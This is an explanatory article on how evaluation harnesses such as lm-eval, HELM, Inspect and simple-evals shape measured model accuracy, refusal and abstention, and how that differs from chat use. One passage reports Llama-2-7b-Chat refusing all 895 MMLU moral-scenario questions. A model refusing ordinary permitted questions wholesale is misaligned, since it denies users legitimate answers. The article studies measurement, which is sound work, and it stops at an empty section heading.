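# How evaluation harness conventions make measured AI behaviour differ from deployed behaviour

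## What an evaluation harness does to a question

An evaluation harness is software that puts test questions to a language model and scores the replies. A language model takes a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) comes next. A chat product such as ChatGPT writes an answer by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. A harness can generate answers in the same way, or it can read the probabilities without generating any text. Developers publish harness scores when they release a model, and safety researchers use the same software to estimate how often a model refuses a request, states a falsehood or admits that it does not know something.

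An evaluation harness usually surrounds a question with instructions, solved examples, lists of options, chat markup and sometimes a system prompt, which is text that a developer, product or harness places before the conversation. Together these form the prompt envelope. People who use a chat product question the same model inside a different envelope. Since the model's output depends on the whole text, changing the envelope can change the answer, or whether the model gives one.

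*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces harnesses' practice of restricting answers to what it calls the Key Problem: people can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models under test. Expert human graders could judge the answers, but they cost too much for most projects. With four fixed options, a program only has to compare letters.

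### From dataset item to score

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, maintains lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval), a widely used open-source harness. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* describes the harness's pipeline, and a single factual question can show each stage.

The dataset item is a row of named fields. Suppose that the row asks in what year the Suez Canal opened, offers 1859, 1869, 1879 and 1889, and marks the second as correct. A task file then supplies a template that turns the row into a prompt. Under the layout that EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* recommends for standard lettered benchmarks, the model receives this:

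```
Question: In what year did the Suez Canal open?
A. 1859
B. 1869
C. 1879
D. 1889
Answer:
```

No instruction comes before the question unless the tester writes one. In this layout the harness does not ask for a reply either. It sends one request per option and gets back the log-probability of that option as a continuation of the prompt. Where an option runs to several tokens, the harness adds up their logarithms:

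log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(token i | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

The harness always records the option with the highest total as the model's answer. If the model had written freely, it might have begun with "The canal opened in" or "I'm not certain", but neither opening can affect the result, because the harness scores only the four continuations it supplied.

The harness can present the same row in other layouts. One drops the letters and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the dates themselves. Another keeps the options but has the model write a response, with instructions to choose the best candidate and end with a set sentence naming its letter. A third shows no options, asks for step-by-step reasoning and prescribes the wording of the last line. A tester switches between layouts by adding a suffix to the task's name on the command line, so two runs on identical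 data can differ in everything the model sees except the question.

A harness can also add chat markup. Developers train chat models on text in which special markers separate the system prompt, the user's turns and the model's turns. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, lm-eval can wrap its prompts in the model's own markers and insert a system prompt at the start. The guide's sample system prompt includes an instruction to answer "by selecting the correct option". With the markers added, any solved examples become a made-up conversation in which the assistant has already answered several questions with a single letter. A task can also supply the first words of the reply, such as "The answer is:", which leaves the model little chance to begin by asking what the user meant.

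When the model does write, the harness has to find the answer in the text. This step, answer extraction, often relies on a search pattern. EleutherAI's *Filters* gives an example that matches the words "The answer is" followed by a number. That pattern would miss "It opened in 1869", a correct reply to the Suez question. Filters can also combine replies. In one configuration for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the harness reports separate scores for the first solution, the majority answer among the first eight, and the majority answer among all 64.

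In the last step, scoring, the harness compares each extracted answer with the key, reduces repeated runs of an item to one value, and averages over items. The Suez question contributes only a one or a zero to the final percentage.

### The same question in a chat product

A member of the public would more likely type "when did the suez canal open". The product places its own system prompt before the question. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/simple-evals*, a May 2025 copy of the readme for OpenAI's test library, records a system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2024, which gave the model's name, maker, architecture and knowledge cutoff, and the current date. Biderman and colleagues list personalisation, safety controls and specialised tools among the features that companies build around a model, and warn that such features complicate any comparison.

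| | Harness, lettered layout | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A complete sentence from the dataset | The user's own, with slips and gaps |
| Candidate answers | Four, one of them right | None |
| Labels | "Question:" and "Answer:" | None |
| Instruction about the form of the answer | None, or an order to give a letter | Usually none |
| System prompt | None, or a line from the tester | The product's own |
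| Earlier turns | None, or solved examples | The real conversation so far |
| Chat markup | Optional | Always present |
| Tools | None unless the task adds them | Often web search and others |
| Output | Four probabilities, or text ending in a letter | Free text |
| Ways to avoid answering | None that earns credit | Admit doubt, ask back, correct the question |
| Number of attempts | One, or many with a vote | Usually one |
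| Judge | A comparison with the key | The reader |

For a fact this familiar, the differences may not matter. A strong model will choose B in the harness, and in the chat window it will write 1869, perhaps adding that digging began in 1859. The differences matter when the model is unsure, when the question has no good answer, or when a careful person would decline to answer. In a chat window the model can say so. In the lettered layout, the harness records whichever option scored highest, even if only slightly, and counts it the same as a confident answer.

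### Defaults of the common harnesses

Many testers run a harness with its default settings, so those defaults often determine how a model is tested. Besides lm-eval, three other harnesses appear often in published work. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) comes from Stanford University. Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI released simple-evals, a small library, to be transparent about the accuracy figures it published with its models. The table shows how each harness handles lettered questions by default; the HELM row describes its MMLU test as of 2023.

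| Harness | Instruction about the answer | System prompt | Chat markup | Reply with no readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | None; the prompt ends in "Answer:" | None | Off | Cannot occur, since the harness compares probabilities |
| HELM (2023) | A topic line and five solved examples | None | None | Wrong |
| Inspect | The whole reply must be "ANSWER:" and a letter | None unless the task adds one | Sent as a chat message | Wrong |
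| simple-evals | Reason first, then give a letter on the last line | "You are a helpful assistant." for GPT-4o; none for the o-series | Sent as a chat message | Nothing to match with the key |

The lm-eval defaults suit base models, which have had no chat training. The function signature in EleutherAI's *Entry Points* sets the system instruction to nothing and the chat template to false, and EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* lists both as options that the user has to request. If a tester forgets to request them, a chat model receives text that contains no conversation, which never happens when people use a chat product. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls* tells people whose instruction-tuned models score below expectation to check the chat template setting first. Multiple-choice tasks in lm-eval also need token probabilities, so the harness cannot run them through an interface that accepts only chat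 messages. A model available only through such an interface has to write out its answers instead, so a table comparing open and closed models may mix two procedures.

Inspect is built from parts called solvers. UK AISI's *Solvers* shows that the default solver calls the model once and adds no words to the question. The multiple-choice solver puts the question in a template with lettered options, and step-by-step reasoning is off unless the tester turns it on, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.solver*. The template's stock wording requires an answer and does not allow the model to decline, hedge or ask a question.

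Inspect's treatment of replies that break the rules is unusually well documented. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a reply in the wrong format counts as incorrect and stays in the denominator, so a model that writes "I don't know" under a lettered question scores zero, just as it would for a wrong answer. An empty reply or a detected refusal gets a separate "no answer" label, but that label is also worth zero, and the default averaging step discards the distinction before the harness computes accuracy. Inspect treats faults in the measurement itself differently, leaving an item out if a second model acts as grader and its verdict is unreadable. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists the reason codes that individual scorers attach, so someone who opens the logs can still tell a blank from a mistake, though the headline accuracy doesn't show the difference.

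In the readme for *simple-evals*, OpenAI describes solved examples and role-playing prompts as leftovers from testing base models and models that followed instructions poorly. It argues that a plain instruction, with room to reason and no examples, better reflects "performance in realistic usage". Removing the examples and role-playing does make the prompts more realistic, but OpenAI's template still opens by announcing a multiple-choice question and prescribes the last line of the response, neither of which is normal in a chat. OpenAI has not updated *simple-evals* for new models since July 2025, though the repository still hosts reference versions of several tests.

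### The MMLU scores of 2023

These details became a public concern in 2023 through the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, which ran on lm-eval. One of its tests was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option questions in 57 subjects. Readers noticed that LLaMA, Meta's model and then the leader, scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports what its staff found when they ran the same models through three implementations of the test: the original code from its creators at Berkeley (Meta had used an adaptation of it), HELM, and lm-eval as of January 2023.

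The prompts differed only slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which lm-eval left out. HELM and lm-eval put "Question:" before the question, and lm-eval put "Choices:" before the options. All three showed five solved examples. The scoring methods differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM required the next token the model generated to be the correct letter. The lm-eval code compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both letter and text. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote", which is not one of the options. The model fails the item under HELM, but passes under the original code if the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

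| Model | Original | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

Under lm-eval, LLaMA-65B scored almost 15 points lower and lost first place to Falcon-40B. The weakest models scored higher. Falcon-7B, which had been barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, gained almost ten points. The gap between LLaMA-65B and Falcon-7B shrank from 38 points to 14, so the choice of code changed both the models' ranking and how far apart they seemed.

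Hugging Face did not vary the prompt and the scoring method separately, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each changed the scores. But the original and HELM differed in both and still agreed to within 2.4 points on every model tested, so scoring whole answers is the more likely cause of the large shifts.

Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU task in lm-eval to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard's models. This made the published numbers comparable, but it did not show whether any of the three procedures predicted how LLaMA would answer a person's question. Biderman and colleagues define a test's validity as the extent to which its score tracks the real-world phenomenon of interest, and they state that lm-eval is meant to make results consistent between runs and models whether or not a test is valid.

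### Four measures and a worked example

Accuracy alone cannot describe a model that sometimes declines to answer. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and A the number of abstentions, where the model declines because it does not know or because the question has no answer. If there are no refusals, where the model declines because it judges a request harmful or improper, the total is N = C + W + A.

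- Accuracy = C / N
- Abstention rate = A / N
- Accuracy on attempted questions = C / (C + W)
- Guess rate = W / (W + A)

The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right. Some testers call it the hallucination rate.

The four differed widely when UK AISI ran a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA on gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, in September 2025. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions without answer options, and UK AISI's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes it as a test of both accuracy and the ability to abstain when uncertain. The model attempted 42.2% of the questions and got 10.8% of the total right, which makes its accuracy on attempted questions 25.6%. It therefore abstained on 57.8% of the total and answered 31.4% wrongly, for a guess rate of about 35%. Its overall accuracy would still have been 10.8% if it had invented an answer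 to every question it missed.

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and can only guess at random on the other 40. If the harness requires an answer to every question, the model gets ten of those 40 right on average. If the harness allows abstention and the model can identify the questions it would be guessing on, it answers 60 and leaves 40 blank.

| | Forced to answer | Free to abstain |
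|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 70% | 100% |
| Guess rate | 100% | 0% |

The forced run scores ten points higher unless the scoring rule deducts marks for errors. Yet the model's knowledge is the same in both columns, and a person relying on it would get 30 false statements from the forced run and none from the other. The ten lucky guesses are an average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼ × ¾), or about 2.7, so the forced score can vary by several points between runs through luck alone.

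Real models can also have partial knowledge. If the example model could rule out two of the four options on each of the 40 hard questions, its expected number of correct guesses would rise from ten to 20, giving an expected forced score of 80%. A forced score therefore combines knowledge, partial knowledge and chance without showing how much each contributes.

### Capability and tendency

The correct column to use in that example depends on whether the tester wants to measure capability, which is what a model can do at its best, or tendency, which is what it does in ordinary use.

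Forcing an answer makes sense when the aim is to measure capability. The 20 correct answers out of 40 in the last variant are evidence of partial knowledge that abstentions would have hidden, and someone testing whether a model could help with a dangerous task has good reason to look for such knowledge. Inspect's Scoring Policy follows the same logic. It defines a scorer's job as reaching a verdict on the model's capability, and by that standard a blank is a failure. Testers also coach the model. Epoch AI documents the standard prompt for SimpleBench, a set of common-sense trick questions with six options, which tells the model that it is an expert and that "you always pick the most realistic answer". Inspect offers an optional step in which a model criticises the first answer and the tested model then tries again. The default text for the critic states that a good answer "NEVER refuses to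 answer".

Each of these devices can raise a capability score, but each also interferes with measuring what the model tends to do. After a critic has pressed the model to answer, the model's rate of abstention or refusal no longer reflects how it would have responded to a user who asked once.

Repeated sampling produces the same conflict. Programming tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the tester draws n samples and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 20 correct samples out of 200, pass@1 is 10% and pass@100 is above 99.99%, but a user who asks once has only about a 10% chance of getting a correct answer. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* notes that a higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's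 choice of tokens more random, can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100.

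## How answer options change measured accuracy

A model that knows nothing about the Suez Canal still has a one-in-four chance of picking the year it opened, 1869, from four dates. Listed options also let a model recognise the right answer instead of recalling it, and rule out options that look wrong. Sometimes a model can pick the right answer from the wording of the options alone, without seeing the question. A person typing a question into a chat window doesn't list options, so a benchmark score can be well above the accuracy that person will get.

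### The floor from chance

Chance is the easiest of these effects to remove. If p is the raw accuracy and N is the number of options, then

corrected accuracy = (p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Correcting for chance rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores zero on average and a perfect run scores one. A raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% on a four-option test and (0.70 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 66.7% on a ten-option test.

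The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question correctly without guessing or picks at random from all the options. The table applies it to the earlier example of a model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing.

| | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, blind guessing on the other 40 | 70% | 64% |
| Corrected | 60% | 60% |
| Expected score, two wrong options ruled out on each of the 40 | 80% | 65% |
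| Corrected | 73.3% | 61.1% |

If the model guesses blindly, the correction recovers the true 60% in both cases. If it can eliminate two wrong options, the corrected score is 13 points too high with four options and one point too high with ten.

Longer lists of options make it harder to find the answer by elimination, but they also make the task itself harder. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) tested whether models could find the one misspelt sentence among correct Korean ones, using 30 misspelt sentences and 1,000 random sets of alternatives for each. In the harder version of the test, the corrected accuracy of EXAONE-4.0-32B, a Korean model, fell from 74.9% with four options to 13.1% with 100. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 98.4% to 85.6%. Tests with padded prompts suggested that text length was not the main cause of the drop.

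Public benchmarks rarely change only the number of answer options. MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, increased the options from four to ten and also made the questions harder. As *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) points out, the resulting drop of 16 to 33% in accuracy reflects both changes.

### Recognition in place of recall

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with and without answer options. Without options, the models wrote their own answers, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared these with the key. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. Every model lost between 24 and 40 points, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. The options also narrowed the measured gap between small and large models. The larger model from each developer led by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without.

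Part of this format gap probably comes from exam questions that have a single answer only when the options are listed. For example, a question about the best next step in treatment may have several defensible answers without them. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question in the three exam sets they used, including any of this kind.

Calculation problems largely avoid this difficulty. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric-science problems, once with four options to pick from and once by having them write a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Across six models, the gap was still 20.5 to 38.3 points after the researchers corrected for chance and accepted any computed value within 20% of the reference.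 Removing items with faulty answer keys cut the range to 12–27 points. Having to write working code may explain some of the gap for the weakest models, but the stronger ones did about equally well in code and in prose on a separate set of problems.

The responses show one way in which answer options help a model reach the correct answer after a wrong calculation. The model computes a value, sees that it is not on the list and picks the nearest option. Without the options to reveal the error, a chat user would have received the wrong number.

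The format gap varies a good deal between tests, and on MMLU Gringras (2026) put it at only 9.2 points.

### Clues in the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items held back from training.

| Benchmark | Content | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
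|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | Common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | Continuing a short text | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic subjects | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level subjects | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 10% | 51% |

Accuracy from the answer options alone, without the question, is 31 points above chance on MMLU-Pro and 14 points above chance on MMLU. The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make clues to the right answer more common. One MMLU-Pro item asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen expands. Nine of its ten options end in "J/K", and the correct one is a bare "0". In another item, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

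Answer options can contain clues to the correct answer, but a model that is also given the question doesn't necessarily use them. On a question about nitrogen, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K. Without special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options without the questions.

Choosing correctly without the question can also involve real reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list with styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question was about recycling. Working out the question uses much the same knowledge as answering it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found both kinds of strategy in models' written reasoning, and found that longer reasoning barely raised accuracy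 when models saw only the options. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, the strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the medical questions from their options, though they may have inferred the questions or remembered them from a public test.

The effect is also large in video tests. According to *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they did not receive the video. Some of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing.

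### Picking a letter or rating each answer

Instead of the letter format, a harness can use the cloze format, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. Each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so testers usually divide that total by the number of tokens or characters.

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats on 22 models, giving them no solved examples. The table gives the average accuracies.

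| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving a pronoun) | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
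| HellaSwag (continuing a short text) | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Cloze does better when an item asks for a natural continuation of a text, which is close to what models learn to produce in training. The letter format suits questions whose options need comparing, such as "Which of the following...?" or lists that end in "None of the above". Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a similar problem when models rated each option separately from 0 to 100. On 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", models scored 12 to 23 points lower with this method than on the ordinary lettered test.

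Lee and colleagues also tried choosing the format item by item. Hand-written rules based on whether an option completes the question grammatically did worse than the better fixed format, by an average of 17.0 points on OpenBookQA. A classifier trained on the models' own successes did better, with average gains of 5.7 to 7.4 points on the three benchmarks that favour cloze. Lee and colleagues conclude that a single fixed format can underestimate a model. The gains are weak evidence for this, however, because the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer. It could have learned to select whichever format biased the model towards that answer.

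### Matching free answers to a reference

Answer matching, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, removes the options. The model under test receives only the question and writes a response. A second model then receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides whether the two answers match. Its instructions allow different wording and extra detail, but the response must contain at least as much information as the reference, and numbers must agree to within 1%. Because the second model doesn't need to solve the problem, its task is easier than that of a judge model, which has to assess correctness without a reference.

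Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method agreed with a trusted verdict on the same free answers, using a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the two verdicts agree, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict is "correct". Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A rule-based checker supplied the trusted verdict on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

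| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Each option shown alone, marked true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

Most of the errors in multiple choice (85%) were false positives: the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer unaided.

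No rule-based checker exists for MMLU-Pro or GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so two of the researchers graded about 800 free answers on each, from four models. They kept only questions that both graders considered specific enough and that had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, recent models that matched free answers to reference answers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, while multiple-choice scores agreed much less. The humans also worked from the reference answers, so the result supports the matching step but doesn't show whether the reference answers were right.

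Model rankings also changed. Among 17 models, chat-tuned commercial ones such as GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they answered without options. Gemma 3 27B and a Llama 70B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell on MMLU-Pro, and Llama 4 Scout and WizardLM 2 fell on GPQA-Diamond. Using a different matching model did not significantly change the rankings. Scores on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model reached only 60%, so a test that looked nearly solved could still distinguish between models. Free-form evaluation cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

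Answer matching does not suit every question. Filtering out unsuitable items removed more than half of the data and left fewer questions on law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague response or listing several answers.

### Training on one format

If multiple-choice accuracy measured only knowledge, training that raised it should also improve free-form answers. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* by rewriting 11,842 multiple-choice items as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, with three wordings of each. They counted an item as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

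| GLM4-9B | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.7% | 26.6% | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained on multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| Trained on all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 92.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve open-ended accuracy. Training on all four formats raised both. That run used more data, but a mixed-format run with the same amount of data as the multiple-choice run also improved open-ended accuracy, to about 31%. A developer who tunes a model on multiple-choice questions can therefore report progress that users will not notice.

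The "at least one format" column is a lenient measure, because blind guessing gets a true/false item right half the time. Even the model trained on all four formats solved fewer than one item in five in every format it was asked in.

### Option order and labels

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 favoured certain letters or positions regardless of content. The bias has shrunk in most newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct MMLU answer to A for every question, then to B, C and D, and compared the four scores. The table shows the difference in points between the best and worst positions when the prompt contained no solved examples.

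| Model | Letter only | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Solved examples can make the bias much worse in a small model. With five of them, the spread for Qwen3-1.7B reached 56.9 points. The bias also varies with language, and GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning. Based on tests of two DeepSeek models, Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to the bias.

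Benchmarks usually spread the correct answers across the letters, so much of this bias cancels out in the total score, but individual answers can still change with the order of the options. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every position and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed at least once. It changed on 20.3% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 22.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 54.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama reasoned first, its accuracy became almost equal across positions, yet its answers still changed on 53.3% of questions. An answer that depends on the order of the options is often close to a guess. Lee and Son tested models with 100 options and found that some struggling models favoured those near the start of the list. The share of HyperCLOVAX-Think's answers that fell in the first ten positions was 53 points higher than the share of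 correct answers there.

Labels and punctuation can change measured accuracy even when a tester controls for the order of the options. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested 48 combinations of labels, brackets and separators on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. They used seven models and five datasets. On one dataset, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV's accuracy by nearly 50 points and took it from second-lowest to first place. One cause was that some models read "(A" as a single token, which didn't match the plain "A" they had to output. Newer models varied less, but the accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini still ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% on another dataset.

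Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the answer options and compared the resulting model rankings with those from multiple choice. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on a second and 0.09 on a third. These values are imprecise because they come from only seven models, and the researchers did not systematically check the model that graded the free-form answers.

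### Where multiple choice holds up

Multiple choice is easy to mark, and it is objective because two laboratories using the same prompt and code will mark the same output identically. A grading model makes its own errors and may be open to manipulation. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, so that a model that does well only when a grading model marks it would look suspicious.

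Models can also keep the same ranking when the format changes. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats by testing six models on 850 pairs of items about one day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, but the models ranked in the same order. Rankings are more likely to hold when the models are far apart and each question has one specific answer. In Chandak and colleagues' study, rankings changed even after the researchers had filtered for questions with one specific answer, so a narrow lead on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that one model will answer users better than another.

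Multiple choice is also a fair test when the real task is choosing from a list. In PubMedQA, for instance, the model judges whether a research abstract supports a claim, and the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Nananukul and Kejriwal left it out of their open-ended comparison because hiding those three options would not change the task.

The news study treats a chatbot's multiple-choice score as an upper bound on how often its free answers will be right. According to the study, real-world accuracy will probably be near the free-response figure or lower, because users phrase their questions less precisely than testers do.

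## How answers are extracted and refusals counted

Harnesses extract answers in three main ways. They compare the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply, search the text for a pattern, or pass the text to a second model. These methods usually give the same result for a single-letter reply, but often give different results for hedged replies and refusals. The tester also needs a rule for counting replies that contain no answer.

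### One hedged reply, read three ways

Suppose a chat model receives the lettered Suez question and writes: "I'm not certain, but I think it opened in 1869, so B. Work began in 1859, which is A." A human reader would record B, the correct answer, and notice some doubt.

A first-token reading ignores everything after the first token. If the most probable first token is "I", which is not an option, the harness compares the probabilities of the four option letters instead. If A has a probability of 0.4%, B 0.3%, and C and D 0.1% each, the harness records A, although the model had only a 0.9% chance of beginning with any of the four.

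When a harness extracts answers by pattern matching, the result depends on the pattern. A harness that accepts only "ANSWER:" followed by a letter finds no answer in this reply. Many harnesses try several patterns in turn, from strict to loose, and a loose final pattern that takes the last standalone capital letter would record A.

A second model can extract the chosen letter or grade the reply against the reference answer. OpenAI's grading prompt for SimpleQA, which *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) reuses, tells the model to label each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The table compares the hedged reply with one that makes no choice.

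| Method | "...so B. Work began in 1859, which is A." | "It was 1859 or 1869. I don't know." |
|---|---|---|
| First token | A, wrong | Whichever letter scores highest |
| Strict pattern | No answer | No answer |
| Last letter standing alone | A, wrong | No answer |
| Model extracts the letter | B, correct | No answer |
| Model grades against "1869" | Correct | Not attempted |

Only the grading model separates an abstention from a badly formatted answer. No method records the doubt in the first reply.

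Loose extraction patterns can also turn an abstention into an answer. MMLU-Pro labels its ten options A to J. *ABCD* (2026) reproduces a fallback pattern from MMLU-Pro's scoring code that matches the last standalone capital letter from A to J. If a model replies "I don't know", the pattern matches the pronoun "I" and returns option I.

### First tokens and written answers in 2024

First-token scoring suited base models, whose free text often couldn't be interpreted as an answer. Chat models can answer in words, but they may open with "Sure" or decline. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token reading disagreed with the written answer in six chat models. They shuffled each question's options ten times and trained a classifier to label the written replies.

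On 414 survey questions about public issues, the two readings disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals were a major cause. Wang and colleagues chart the share of mismatches that involved refusals but don't state the number. The smaller model refused 51.4% of the time, so even if every refusal produced a mismatch, other causes, such as conversational openings, would account for about 15 percentage points.

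They also ran the comparison on MMLU, telling the models to give only a single letter.

| Model | Readings disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7b-Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

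For Llama-2-7b-Chat, more than half of the recorded answers changed with the extraction method, but accuracy changed by only six points. Many of the answers must have changed from one wrong answer to another, or changes from right to wrong must have offset changes from wrong to right.

A solved example in the prompt could further distort the first-token results. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for about 85% of Llama-2-70b-Chat's survey answers, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

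A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap for Gemma-7b, which scored 30.2% on MMLU when answers were taken from the first token and 50.8% when they were taken from the written text. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter came later, but reading a later token helped only slightly. The paper also found that Llama-2-7b-Chat refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios. Its text score was therefore zero, but the first-token method still recorded a letter for each question.

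These models are long out of date, and the Mistral models already showed little disagreement in 2024, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models. But lm-eval's default method for lettered tasks still cannot record a refusal unless the tester includes refusal as an answer option.

### Extraction errors in recent tests

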